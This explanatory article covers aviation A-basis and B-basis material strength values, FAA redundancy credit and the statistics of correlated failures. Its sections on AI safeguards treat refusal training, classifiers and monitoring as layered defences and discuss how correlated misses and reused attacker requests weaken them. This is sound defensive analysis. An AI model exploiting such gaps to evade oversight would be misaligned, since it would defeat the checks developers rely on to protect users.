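# A-basis and B-basis material values, and whether layered AI safeguards earn credit for redundancy

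## What are A-basis and B-basis values, and what do they have to do with AI safeguards?

A-basis and B-basis values are statistical minimum strengths for the metals and composites in aircraft. An A-basis value is a strength that at least 99% of the material should reach or exceed, with 95% confidence. A B-basis value is defined the same way, but with 90% of the material instead of 99%. American aviation rules require A-basis values where a single structural member carries the load, but allow B-basis values where other members can take over the load if one fails. This allowance is a form of credit, meaning that less has to be proved about each part because others back it up.

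AI developers face a similar question. They place several safeguards around a model, none of which catches every harmful request, and they may be tempted to require less of each one because the others are there. Aviation has a written rule for such cases and a long record of parts that broke. Its rules and handbooks cover only materials, so the comparison with AI safeguards is an analogy made for this analysis, not an established practice in either field.

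### Why designers do not use the average strength

Specimens of the same material and size break at different loads. *Statistics of Fracture* (Roylance, 2001), an MIT course text, gives the results of thirty tensile tests of one graphite/epoxy composite at room temperature. The weakest specimen broke at 65.5 thousand pounds per square inch (kpsi) and the strongest at 82.84, and the mean was 73.28. Eighteen of the thirty broke below the mean, so a designer who relied on it would be assuming a strength that more than half of the specimens lacked.

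The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their mean, was 4.63 kpsi in these tests, or 6.3% of the mean. This scatter is ordinary, since Roylance gives 1% to 10% as the common range for tensile strength. In *Allowables for Structural Composites*, Nettles uses the idea of the weakest link to explain why engineers should design with the lower test results.

To set a basis value, engineers choose a share of the material in advance and then estimate the strength that share can reach. This gives the designer a better limit than the lowest test result on record, which depends on how many specimens the laboratory broke. Thirty more tests might well turn up a weaker one.

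### What the two percentages mean

*Statistical Methods*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (MIL-HDBK-17-1F, 2002), gives the exact definitions. The department maintained the handbook jointly with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An A-basis value is a 95% lower confidence bound on the first percentile of a population of measurements. The first percentile is the strength that 1% of the material falls below. A B-basis value is a 95% lower confidence bound on the tenth percentile, the strength that 10% of the material falls below.

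Each definition contains two percentages, which account for different kinds of uncertainty. The 99% or 90% accounts for variation between pieces of the material, which remains however many pieces a laboratory tests. The 95% accounts for the laboratory's limited knowledge. Because it has tested only a few specimens, the laboratory does not know where the first or tenth percentile lies, so it has to publish a deliberately low estimate.

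The handbook illustrates the 95% with a material whose strength follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1000 megapascals and a standard deviation of 125. The tenth percentile is then about 840 megapascals. A laboratory that does not know this tests ten specimens and calculates a B-basis value. A different ten specimens would give a different value. Over many repetitions, 95% of the calculated values would fall below 840. The other 5% would be too high, and the laboratories that published them could not tell from their own data.

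A-basis and B-basis values therefore have the same confidence level. They differ in the share of material that may be weaker than the design assumes, which is 1% for an A-basis value and 10% for a B-basis value.

### The lower tolerance bound

Statisticians call a number of this kind a lower tolerance bound. When strengths follow a normal distribution, the calculation is short:

basis value = mean − k × standard deviation

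The mean and standard deviation come from the tested specimens. The factor k comes from a published table and depends on the percentile and the number of specimens. With unlimited data, k is 2.326 for A-basis and 1.282 for B-basis, which are the distances, in standard deviations, from the middle of the bell curve down to its first and tenth percentiles.

If a material has a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, then with unlimited data its A-basis value is 100 − 2.326 × 5, or about 88.4, and its B-basis value is 100 − 1.282 × 5, or about 93.6. A designer who may use the B-basis value can let the material carry about 6% more stress. A plain rod in tension then needs nearly 6% less cross-section for the same load, a saving that matters in an aircraft.

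No laboratory has unlimited data, and k rises to make up for the shortage. MIL-HDBK-17-1F gives an approximation for the B-basis factor that shows where the increase comes from, with n as the number of specimens:

k ≈ 1.282 + exp(0.958 − 0.520 ln n + 3.19/n)

The 1.282 is the fixed distance to the tenth percentile. Everything after it is a correction for limited sample size, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for larger samples. The table below applies the handbook's exact factors to samples of different sizes, assuming each sample has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5.

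| Specimens tested | k, A-basis | A-basis value | k, B-basis | B-basis value | Extra stress under B-basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.741 | 71.3 | 3.408 | 83.0 | 16% |
| 10 | 3.981 | 80.1 | 2.355 | 88.2 | 10% |
| 30 | 3.064 | 84.7 | 1.778 | 91.1 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.684 | 86.6 | 1.527 | 92.4 | 7% |
| Unlimited | 2.326 | 88.4 | 1.282 | 93.6 | 6% |

Both values fall as the sample shrinks, and the A-basis value falls faster. A B-basis value from ten specimens (88.2) is slightly lower than an A-basis value from unlimited data (88.4). Testing too few specimens can therefore lower the design value as much as switching from B-basis to the stricter A-basis does.

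The thirty composite tests show the same effect in real measurements. Roylance calculates a B-basis value of 65.05 kpsi, just under the weakest specimen. Applying the handbook's A-basis factor for thirty specimens to the same mean and standard deviation gives about 59.1 kpsi, far below any measured strength. The A-basis value therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve in a region without data. The assumed shape affects even the B-basis value, which drops from 65.05 to 62.89 kpsi when Roylance fits a Weibull distribution (another curve that engineers commonly use for fracture) to the same thirty results.

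Small samples also give unstable basis values. In one of the handbook's examples, five specimens broke at 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 kpsi, which yields a B-basis value of 195 kpsi. Under plausible assumptions about the material, the next five specimens could yield a value as low as 180 or as high as 220. An A-basis value needs about three times as many specimens as a B-basis value to be equally reproducible, as long as the material's standard deviation is under 15% of its mean.

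The number of specimens can itself mislead. Specimens from one batch of raw material tend to resemble each other, so the second specimen from a batch tells the laboratory less than the first did. The handbook offers a rough correction. If each batch supplies J specimens, and ρ is the correlation between any two specimens from the same batch, the laboratory needs

[1 + (J − 1)ρ] × n

specimens to learn as much as it would from n unrelated ones. At ρ = 0 nothing changes. At ρ = 1 each batch consists of J copies of a single number, and all but one of the copies are wasted effort. For a middling correlation of 0.5 and batches of three, a plan for fifteen specimens grows to thirty.

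According to Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), a summary of the MMPDS handbook, the published A-basis value for a metal is the lower of the statistical bound and the minimum strength in the material's specification. The B-basis value is the statistical bound alone. The published A-basis value can therefore be more conservative than the statistics require.

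A-basis and B-basis values describe a bulk material, not a finished part. A draft FAA policy statement, *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, distinguishes the material allowable, a property of the bulk material, from the design value, which accounts for features such as holes and notches and conditions such as temperature and moisture. Roylance warns more bluntly about whole structures and mentions an aircraft study in which failures occurred over a wide range, both above and below the load calculated statistically to be safe.

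### When a test can only pass or fail

Some tests give a pass or fail result instead of a strength measurement. A bolt either holds at a given load or breaks, and an AI safeguard either blocks a harmful request or lets it through. These results have no useful mean or standard deviation, but counting passes and failures gives the same kind of guarantee.

If exactly 1% of items fail, the probability that n independently chosen items all pass is 0.99^n, which is 0.0495 for n = 299. If more than 1% fail, 299 passes in a row are even less likely. A tester who sees 299 passes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of items fail. With 298 trials the probability is 0.05004, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence.

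For a failure rate of 10%, the probability of no failures in n trials is 0.90^n. This is 0.052 at n = 28 and drops below 0.05, to 0.047, at n = 29. Zero failures in 29 trials therefore support the claim that at most 10% fail. As a rule of thumb, the required number of trials without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

MIL-HDBK-17-1F reaches the same two counts from measured strengths. If no standard curve fits the data, a laboratory can rank its results and take the lowest of 299 as the A-basis value, or the lowest of 29 as the B-basis value. With fewer results, this method gives no value, and the laboratory must use another. The laboratory may use the second-lowest result if it has 473 results for A-basis or 46 for B-basis. In pass/fail terms, one failure in 473 trials still supports the claim that at most 1% fail, and one failure in 46 still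 supports the claim that at most 10% fail.

The counts are attractive for AI testing because they require no theory of how a safeguard works, but the trials must be independent and drawn at random from the population of interest. Testing a safeguard on 299 rewordings of one harmful request is close to testing a single batch with ρ near 1, and gives far less evidence than 299 independent trials would. Random sampling is the harder requirement to meet, because attackers search for a request that works and then reuse it. If a safeguard stops all of last year's attacks in testing, that supports a claim only about similar requests. The handbook states a general form of this limit for materials: no statistical procedure can make up for tests that do not measure the desired property.

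### One load path or several

The guarantee a part needs depends on what happens when it breaks. The American rule for large aeroplanes, *Material strength properties and material design values* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1964), requires the 99% guarantee for a single load path, where one member carries the load and its failure would destroy the component's integrity. It requires the 90% guarantee for redundant structure, where other members can safely take the load of one that fails.

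A bookshelf that hangs from one bracket needs a very good bracket, because the shelf falls if it fails. If the shelf rests on six brackets and one pulls out of the wall, the other five can still hold the books, provided they have strength to spare and their screws are not in the same crumbling plaster.

A structure can have several members and still not be redundant in this sense. An example on the website of AFGROW, a program for analysing crack growth, shows a fitting with several lugs around one pinned connection. If one lug breaks, the load moves to the intact lugs, which is described as good design practice. The fitting still does not qualify as fail-safe structure with multiple load paths under the Air Force criteria used in the example.

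### The safeguards around an AI model

A layer here means one safeguard around an AI model, and a stack means all the layers a developer deploys together. A miss is a harmful request, output or action that a layer lets through. Most layers are one of three kinds.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of declining harmful requests until it usually declines them. A miss occurs when the model still gives a harmful answer, often to a request that a user has disguised or reworded to get one.

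Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before or while it reaches the user. Either can stop an exchange that refusal training would have let through. Either can also block a harmless exchange by mistake, which limits how strict a developer can make it.

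Monitoring covers a longer stretch of activity, such as a whole conversation, an account's history, or the series of actions an AI agent takes on a computer. Automated systems or human reviewers look for signs of misuse or harmful behaviour by the model, and the developer can then halt the agent or close the account. Some monitors work in real time. Others find the problem only after the harmful output has left the system, so they limit the damage but don't prevent the first failure.

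Comparing layered AI safeguards to redundant load paths is useful, but there is one difference. When a bracket breaks, its neighbours have to carry its load. A request that gets past an input classifier doesn't add to the next layer's load, but it may be of a kind that the next layer also handles poorly.

For a developer with a single layer, an A-basis standard would mean catching something like 299 independent harmful cases without a miss. A developer with three layers might prefer to show 29 clean cases for each. Each layer would need about a tenth of the testing, but could miss up to ten times as many cases. This raises the question of whether a developer may test each layer less because it has others. Two layers that each miss 10% of cases could together be as good as one that misses 1%, or no better than either alone, depending on how many of the same cases they miss.

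## When may an aircraft part use B-basis values?

A part of a large American aeroplane may use a B-basis value only if it belongs to redundant structure. The rule's current wording is in *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The two clauses

Paragraph (b) of the rule requires manufacturers to choose design values that minimise the chance of structural failure due to material variability, and it sets the percentages. The 99% clause covers loads "eventually distributed through a single member within an assembly", where the component would lose its structural integrity if that member failed. Because of the word "eventually", a bolt needs an A-basis value if all of a load passes through it, even if ten ribs collect that load first. A manufacturer cannot claim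 the lower percentage by arguing that the aeroplane could still land, because the rule's threshold is the loss of the component.

The 90% clause covers redundant structure, where loads would be "safely distributed to other load carrying members" if individual elements failed. The clause sets no minimum number of members, so whether a structure qualifies depends on what happens to the loads after an element fails.

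Suppose two rods share a load equally, and each is just strong enough for its half. If one breaks, the other has to carry the whole load, and it breaks too. The second rod therefore provides no redundancy and adds another way to fail, because one weak rod is enough to break both. With B-basis values, up to 10% of rods may be weaker than the design assumes, so the chance that at least one of two independent rods is too weak is up to 19%. With A-basis values, that chance is up to about 2%.

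The rule doesn't define "safely." Other rules set the residual strength, which is the load a damaged structure must still carry.

Some parts fit neither clause. For example, a bracket may be the only support for a minor item, so no other member takes its load if it breaks, but the component may remain sound without it. Taken literally, paragraph (b) gives no percentage for such a bracket.

The credit for redundancy only lowers the percentage from 99 to 90. The material must still meet an approved specification, and the manufacturer must still account for temperature and moisture where they significantly affect an essential component.

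AC 25.613-1, the FAA's 2003 advisory circular on this section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists direct and reflected sunlight, the hottest outside air, and heat from a black runway as factors in a control surface's maximum temperature. Even a highly redundant composite part needs a B-basis value that holds under such conditions, not just at room temperature.

### Which parts qualify

Published examples go back at least to 1954, when the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a forerunner of the FAA, issued *Airplane Airworthiness; Normal, Utility, and Aerobatic Categories*, a manual for smaller aeroplanes. The manual describes a single member in almost the same words as today's rule. It gives a reason only for the spar caps, so the other entries in the last column below are inferences.

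| Part | Class in the 1954 manual | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wing lift strut | Single member | The wing loses its brace |
| Spar in a two-spar wing | Single member | The other spar cannot carry the wing alone |
| Spar cap at a cut-out or in the wing centre section | Single member | Only the caps carry the load there |
| Main attachment fitting that depends on one bolt | Single member | The joint comes apart |
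| Sheet with stiffeners | Redundant structure | The sheet and the other stiffeners take the load |
| Joint with several rivets or bolts | Redundant structure | The remaining fasteners take the load |

An attachment lug with one bolt therefore counts as a single member. A lug is a projecting eye that holds a bolt or pin, and if the eye tears open, nothing else keeps the joint together. A wing panel with several stiffeners, which are strips that run along a thin sheet and keep it from buckling, counts as redundant. If one stiffener breaks, the sheet can pass its load to the neighbouring ones.

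The manual's entry for spars, the main beams that run along a wing, shows why counting members is not enough. It classes each spar in a two-spar wing as a single member, because two spars were too few for either to count as backup for the other.

Spar caps are the upper and lower edges of a spar, which carry most of its bending load. Under the manual, they need A-basis values at places such as cut-outs, where the caps alone transmit the load. Away from a cut-out, the wing skin may share the load, so one continuous cap could need A-basis values over part of its length and qualify for B-basis values over the rest.

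The list is a limited guide to modern design because the Civil Aeronautics Administration issued it for smaller aircraft and it sorts parts by type. Section 25.613 has no such list. Under its wording, a row of rivets qualifies for B-basis values only if the remaining rivets could safely carry the load of a broken one.

### Credit for testing the part itself

A manufacturer can also justify a higher design value by testing. By 1954 some manufacturers wanted to design single members to more than the minimum strength guaranteed by the material's specification, and they proposed "premium selection" of the material. The Civil Aeronautics Administration agreed, provided they tested at least one specimen of each individual item before using it and confirmed that the item was as strong as the design assumed. This exception is now paragraph (e) of the rule.

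Premium selection replaces an estimate for the whole material with a measurement of each piece. The example material from earlier, with a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, has an A-basis value of 84.7, based on thirty specimens. A designer who needs a value of 95 can use it if the factory tests a specimen from every piece for as long as production lasts, and rejects any piece whose specimen falls short. If the material follows a normal distribution with exactly that mean and standard deviation, the factory will reject about 16% of its pieces.

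The FAA's circular on this section of the Code of Federal Regulations also recommends that the design drawing state the test procedure and the pass mark, and that the tests allow for any material whose strength depends on the direction of the load.

The 1954 manual also gave credit for evidence about castings and fittings. Castings inspected only by eye needed a safety factor of 2.0. The factor fell below 1.3 if the manufacturer tested at least three sample castings and inspected every casting by eye and by X-ray. In some cases, the administration let a manufacturer gradually X-ray fewer castings once there was statistical proof that its quality control worked.

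Fittings, the parts that join one structural member to another, needed an extra factor of at least 1.15, which raised the load they had to withstand in the calculation by at least 15%. The manufacturer could avoid this factor by load-testing the fitting under realistic stresses, with the surrounding structure included, or by using a joint design with comprehensive test data. For the example material, with thirty specimens, the gap between A-basis and B-basis values is only 8%. The designer of a lug could therefore gain more from a realistic test of the assembled joint than from using B-basis values instead of A-basis values.

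Paragraph (f) of the current rule allows any other design value that the FAA's Administrator approves. The circular gives the example of "S" values, which are minimum strengths from a material's specification. The FAA decides case by case whether to approve values that manufacturers have used before, after considering where the values came from, how they have performed in service and what the part does.

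### From handbook tables to percentages

The two grades of design value are older than the percentages in the large-aeroplane rule. In 1954 the rule for smaller aeroplanes required only that the chance of material variation leaving a structure under-strength be "extremely remote". It referred to handbooks for the numbers, including Air Force-Navy-Commerce's *Strength of Metal Aircraft Elements*, whose revised edition appeared in 1955.

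The handbook's columns headed "Army-Navy" gave values that about 90% of the material would equal or exceed. Its other columns gave the minimums that material specifications guaranteed. According to the Civil Aeronautics Administration, designers had to use the guaranteed minimums for single members but could use the 90% values for redundant structures. The manual's account of the columns gives neither a confidence level nor the percentage of the material that would meet the guaranteed minimums.

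MIL-HDBK-5, a military handbook for metals, later replaced this one. Manufacturers of large aeroplanes then had to use the A or B values printed in MIL-HDBK-5 or in its companion handbooks for other materials, unless the FAA approved something else. The FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) explains that Amendment 25-72 replaced the handbooks in the rule with probability and confidence levels. Manufacturers could choose their own test procedures and statistical methods, and the same levels applied to metals and non-metals.

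Official sources disagree about the date of Amendment 25-72. The eCFR and the FAA's 2003 rule give 20 July 1990, but the advisory circular puts the change in 1992. The 1992 date already appears in a 1997 draft, which the FAA reproduces in *Material Strength Properties and Design Values*, the file of the advisory committee that worked on the later revision. The 1990 date is more credible because it comes with a citation to the Federal Register notice.

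As a side effect, the amendment removed the Administrator's power to approve other design values. Some manufacturers used handbook values without separately showing that the values met the new probability and confidence levels. These manufacturers now needed an "equivalent safety finding", an FAA decision that their approach was as safe as the rule's.

A preliminary FAA evaluation of September 1997, in the same committee file, estimated what each way of complying would cost:

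| Way of complying | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Test programme for one typical material, such as titanium or high-strength steel | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Sample tests of one part over a run of 300 aeroplanes | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| Equivalent safety finding | $100,000 to $150,000 |

The total cost of a test programme depended on how many materials, product forms and heat treatments the manufacturer used, while the total cost of sample tests depended on the number of parts. The low price of testing one part could therefore give a misleading impression of the total.

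The FAA gave the problem to its advisory committee in January 1995 and restored the Administrator's power in August 2003. Manufacturers could again use the A and B values from the handbooks without further statistical analysis. The FAA expected the change to save them at least $100,000 on each new aircraft certification.

By then the MMPDS handbook had succeeded MIL-HDBK-5. Its first edition came out on 31 January 2003, the same day as the last edition of MIL-HDBK-5. The FAA treated the two as technically equivalent and directed all later changes to MMPDS.

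The 2024 edition of MMPDS added a second volume for newer materials and joining methods, such as 3D-printed parts and friction stir welding. This volume provides for C-basis and D-basis values, which correspond to the same 99% and 90% requirements as A-basis and B-basis values, but as of the 2024 edition it contains no strengths. Under the draft FAA policy, manufacturers who use C-basis or D-basis values will generally have to show that their own material is equivalent to the material on which the published value is based.

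These materials need the extra evidence because their strength depends heavily on how a factory makes them. Even two machines of the same model can produce different results. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its process is stable, and it may have to test again after changing an important setting. Redundancy does not remove this requirement, which applies to both C-basis and D-basis values.

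### Helicopters, small aeroplanes and military aircraft

The helicopter rules make the same distinction. For smaller rotorcraft, the eCFR's *§ 27.613 Material strength properties and design values* requires 99% probability for a single member and 90% for redundant structure, both with 95% confidence. The draft FAA policy describes the same requirements for larger rotorcraft under section 29.613.

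The small-rotorcraft rule still lists MIL-HDBK-5 as an acceptable source of values. The handbook is out of publication, but manufacturers can use MMPDS in its place. The rule also includes the exception for testing a specimen of each item, but omits the word "premium".

The FAA has dropped the percentages for small aeroplanes. The older rule, *§ 23.613 Material strength properties and design values* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), required 99% probability with 95% confidence for single members and had a separate clause for redundant structure. The current rule, section 23.2260 in the eCFR's *Design*, requires probabilities that "account for the criticality of the structural element", but it gives no number and does not mention redundancy.

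Criticality overlaps with redundancy, but it depends on how serious the loss of an element would be rather than on whether other members can take over its load. The newer wording can therefore cover the minor bracket that fits neither clause of section 25.613. It also lets manufacturers use finer grades than 99% and 90%. The disadvantage is that a manufacturer and a regulator have to agree on the right probability, because the rule gives no number. Manufacturers can still use the old percentages to comply if the FAA accepts them.

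The rules for balloons and propellers also don't set fixed percentages for different kinds of structure. The propeller rule lets a manufacturer use experience, tests or both to establish that a material is suitable and durable.

Military practice supplied the 90% columns in the old handbook. A U.S. Air Force structures bulletin requires that when a load path fails, the remaining structure withstand the design limit load, normally the highest load that designers expect in service, both at the moment of failure and afterwards. This requirement defines the safe transfer of load in measurable terms, though it does not address the choice between A-basis and B-basis values.

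### What the credit is worth

The benefit of using a B-basis value grows as the material varies more. A-basis values lie further down the bell curve than B-basis values, so the gap between them grows as the curve widens. The next table shows how much more stress a designer may allow under B-basis than under A-basis. It uses the exact k factors from MIL-HDBK-17-1F and assumes a normal distribution.

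| Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | 10 specimens | 30 specimens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 27.0% | 18.5% | 13.6% |

These rows span the range Roylance gives as common for tensile strength. The credit is hardly worth claiming for a very consistent material, but it can decide whether a design in a variable one is light enough. Roylance's graphite/epoxy composite is in between. A redundant part made from it is allowed to carry 10% more stress than a non-redundant one, so a plain rod in tension would need about 9% less cross-section.

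The benefit looks largest at ten specimens, mostly because small samples lower A-basis values the most. A manufacturer whose part has a single load path can therefore recover some of the lost strength by testing more material, without adding backup members.

The weight saved also depends on what determines the part's size. According to the FAA's circular on this section of the Code of Federal Regulations, designers use typical values for a material's moduli, which measure its stiffness. A thin panel may need its thickness mainly to resist buckling, which often depends more on stiffness than on strength. Even if B-basis strengths are allowed for such a panel, using them may save little or no weight.

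## Why does redundancy justify a weaker material guarantee?

Neighbouring members provide backup in redundant structure, which is an intuitive reason to allow B-basis values there, but it doesn't explain the choice of 99% and 90%. The FAA's 2003 circular on section 25.613 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives no reason for those figures, so any argument for them is a reconstruction.

### Where the load goes

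Aircraft designers use a limit load, the highest load expected in service, and an ultimate load, which is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. To meet the second requirement, designers make each member thick enough to keep its stress at ultimate load within the A-basis or B-basis value.

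Suppose three identical rods share a limit load of 90 kilonewtons (kN). Each rod then carries 30 kN, and in ordinary flight it carries less. Ultimate load is 135 kN, so each rod needs a strength of 45 kN.

One of the rods then turns out to be weaker than the design assumes, or develops a crack. If the metal is ductile, the rod may yield before it breaks, stretching permanently but still carrying load, while the other two rods take most of any further increase. If the rod breaks, its whole share moves to the other two. At limit load each of them must then carry 45 kN, which is exactly the strength the designer gave it.

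The surviving rods may also have cracks. An example on the AFGROW website assumes that a neighbouring member started with a crack of 0.005 inches, which has grown since. When the first member fails, the stress at the tips of the remaining cracks jumps, and the cracks grow much faster. To qualify as fail-safe structure with multiple load paths, the structure must leave enough time for an inspection between the first failure and the final one.

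Redundancy therefore helps only if someone finds the broken member in time. The FAA advisory circular *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) describes detection before damage becomes critical as "the ultimate control". It also gives redundant structure a credit that depends on detection. To schedule the first inspection of a single load path, a manufacturer must assume the part has the largest flaw that production or service would probably cause, and calculate how fast that flaw would grow. For multiple load paths, the manufacturer may instead rely on fatigue tests with a suitable margin, but only if it shows that crews will find and repair a failed member before the rest of the structure fails. If a failure could stay hidden, the redundant structure is treated as a single load path.

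### How much the damaged structure must carry

Section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, sets the minimum residual strength of a damaged structure, which must withstand the limit loads from manoeuvres, gusts, rolling and yawing. A pressurised cabin must also withstand 1.15 times the maximum normal pressure difference between inside and outside, with no other loads acting.

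The rule treats the loads that a damaged structure must carry as ultimate loads. *Factor of safety*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, doesn't require designers to multiply ultimate loads by 1.5. A damaged structure must therefore carry only the limit load in flight, while an intact one must carry 1.5 times that load.

The number of members therefore matters. In the next table, the limit load is still 90 kN, and the members are assumed to share it equally before and after one breaks.

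| Members | Strength of each, sized for ultimate load | Load on each survivor at limit load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5 kN | 90 kN | Survivor breaks |
| 3 | 45 kN | 45 kN | Survivors just hold |
| 4 | 33.75 kN | 30 kN | Survivors hold with 12.5% to spare |
| 6 | 22.5 kN | 18 kN | Survivors hold with 25% to spare |

With two rods, the ordinary factor of safety does not make either rod strong enough to back up the other. The designer would have to raise the strength of each from 67.5 to 90 kN. With three or more rods, the strength already provided for ultimate load covers the loss of one.

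Real structures rarely share load this evenly, and the members next to a break usually take more than their share. The FAA therefore recommends simulating damage where it would put the most stress on neighbouring elements and where inspectors would have trouble seeing it. In a test, engineers can cut a crack with a fine saw or remove a bolt to represent a broken one. The damage may go beyond one member, as in one FAA example of a completely severed frame or stiffener together with a detectable crack in the skin beside it.

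The required load is lower for sudden damage, such as a burst engine or a collision with a four-pound bird. The structure then only has to withstand the loads reasonably expected during the rest of that flight, and the manufacturer can assume the pilot will slow down and avoid turbulence. Crews are likely to notice such damage at once, whereas a hidden crack may stay in the aeroplane for many flights. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets manufacturers ignore dynamic effects in these cases, although when a member snaps, the load on its neighbours can briefly rise above the level at which it settles.

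The FAA says manufacturers may use average material properties to calculate residual strength. An average gives a weaker guarantee than a B-basis value, because about half of the surviving members will be weaker than average if strengths follow a bell curve. The calculation for the damaged structure therefore doesn't need the 90% guarantee, which applies to the intact structure at ultimate load. One plausible reason is that a damaged aeroplane will rarely meet its limit load before it is repaired.

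### Ten per cent of ten per cent

The simplest argument for the 90% figure uses two members, each with up to a 10% chance of being weaker than its B-basis value. If the two chances are independent, both members are too weak in at most 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. An A-basis value allows the same 1% for a single member, so the pair seems to provide the same protection as one member with the stricter guarantee.

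If the chances are not independent, the calculation needs one more term. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that each member is too weak, and let phi be the correlation between the two events. Then

P(both) = p1 p2 + phi √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

Phi is 0 if the events are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The formula follows from the definition of correlation and holds for any two yes-or-no events, including misses by two AI layers, though phi for those misses has to come from tests. If each event has a 10% chance, the chance that both happen is 1% plus 9% times phi.

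| Phi | Both members too weak | Chance that the second is too weak if the first is | Chance allowed for each if both may be too weak in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% | 6.4% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1% |

The last column shows how quickly the case for a concession weakens as phi rises. At a phi of 0.5, each member could have only a 2% chance of being too weak, which is much closer to the A-basis requirement than to the B-basis one.

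Phi can be low even when one of two members adds no protection. Suppose one member is too weak 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and the first is too weak every time the second is. The first member then adds no protection, yet phi is only about 0.30. Phi can reach 1 only when both members are equally likely to be too weak.

Adding a second member made of the same material does not raise the 95% confidence, because the designer uses one B-basis value for both members. There is a 5% chance that the laboratory set this value too high, in which case it is too high for both. The claim that both members are too weak in at most 1% of cases therefore still has only 95% confidence, even if their strengths are independent.

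A bigger problem is that the argument works only for two members. Many redundant structures have more than two, and can tolerate the loss of one but not of two. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being too weak, at least two are too weak in 2.8% of structures with three members, 11% of those with six and 26% of those with ten. On this reasoning, a joint with ten rivets would need a stricter guarantee than one with two. That seems backwards, because losing one rivet in ten puts much less extra load on the rest than losing one of two would.

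The FAA normally evaluates damaged structure by assuming that specific damage has occurred and checking whether the rest of the structure holds, not by multiplying probabilities. It accepts a probabilistic analysis of multiple load paths where appropriate, if the manufacturer can show that loss of the aeroplane is extremely improbable and the statistics come from tests or operating experience. Multiplying 10% by 10% on the assumption that the failures are independent would not meet that standard.

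### Why several members vary less than one

Another argument works better for structures with many members. If the members are ductile, a weak one yields but keeps carrying what it can, and stronger ones carry the rest of the load. The structure's strength is then roughly the sum of its members' strengths, so a weak member matters less because a strong one probably makes up for it.

For a material with normally distributed strength and unlimited test data, 10% of single members are weaker than the B-basis value. If two independent members share the load, their average strength is below that value in 3.5% of cases. With four members the figure is 0.5%, which is below the 1% that an A-basis value allows. This argument supports B-basis values more strongly for a stiffened panel or a long row of rivets than for a pair of members. It is also less convincing for brittle materials, because a brittle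 member drops its whole load when it breaks.

A separate concession in the Code of Federal Regulations fits this explanation. A manufacturer can prove the strength of a flight structure by testing an example, but that example may contain unusually strong material. Section 25.307(d) therefore requires the manufacturer to apply a correction factor to the result, unless several elements contribute to the structure's total strength and the load of a failed element moves to other paths. The FAA's *AC 25.307-1* (2014) traces the correction for single load paths to 1970.

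The exception can help a redundant structure more than using B-basis values does. Suppose a test structure made of average material fails at 1.6 times limit load. For the example material, with a mean strength of 100 and an A-basis value of 84.7, correcting in proportion to strength would reduce the result to about 1.36, below the required 1.5. A redundant structure with the same test result would pass because it needs no correction. No reason is given in the rule, but the reference to total strength suggests that differences between elements are expected to average out. A structure with many elements is unlikely to consist entirely of unusually strong ones, unless they all came from the same unusually good material.

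### Members from the same batch

Both arguments assume that the strengths of different members are independent, but pieces from the same batch tend to have similar strengths. MIL-HDBK-17-1F treats the strength of a composite specimen as the sum of the material's overall mean, a shift shared by all specimens from the same batch, and random scatter between specimens.

For planning how many specimens to test, the handbook suggests a correlation of 0.5 between the strengths of specimens from the same batch, which is a working assumption rather than a measured value. This differs from phi, which is the correlation between failures to reach the design value. If strengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, two members from the same batch will both be weaker than the tenth percentile in about 3.2% of cases, which gives a phi of about 0.25. The pair is then about three times as likely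 to be too weak as the simple argument implies, but still much less likely to be too weak than a single member.

Correlation weakens the averaging argument more. The next table gives the share of structures whose average member strength is below the B-basis value, again for normally distributed strengths and unlimited data.

| Members sharing the load | Independent strengths | Correlation of 0.5 between strengths |
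|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 10 | Below 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 3.5% |

Adding members averages out the scatter between them but cannot remove a shift common to all of them. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of members does no better than two independent ones. Above a correlation of about 0.30, no number of members brings the share down to 1%.

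Under the same assumption, the share of members weaker than the B-basis value can vary a lot from one aeroplane to the next. It would be about 21% in a batch whose average is one standard deviation below that of other batches, more than half in a batch two standard deviations below, and almost zero in a batch one standard deviation above. A B-basis value calculated with the handbook's method for data from several batches applies to a random piece from a random future batch, so it does not guarantee that 90% of the pieces in any particular wing will be strong enough.

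Section 25.613 does not require manufacturers to make redundant members from different batches. A definition on the FAA's website describes multiple load path structure as having "independently fastened or bonded" members. This physical independence stops a crack in one member from running straight into the next, but two stiffeners with separate fasteners can still come from the same poor batch.

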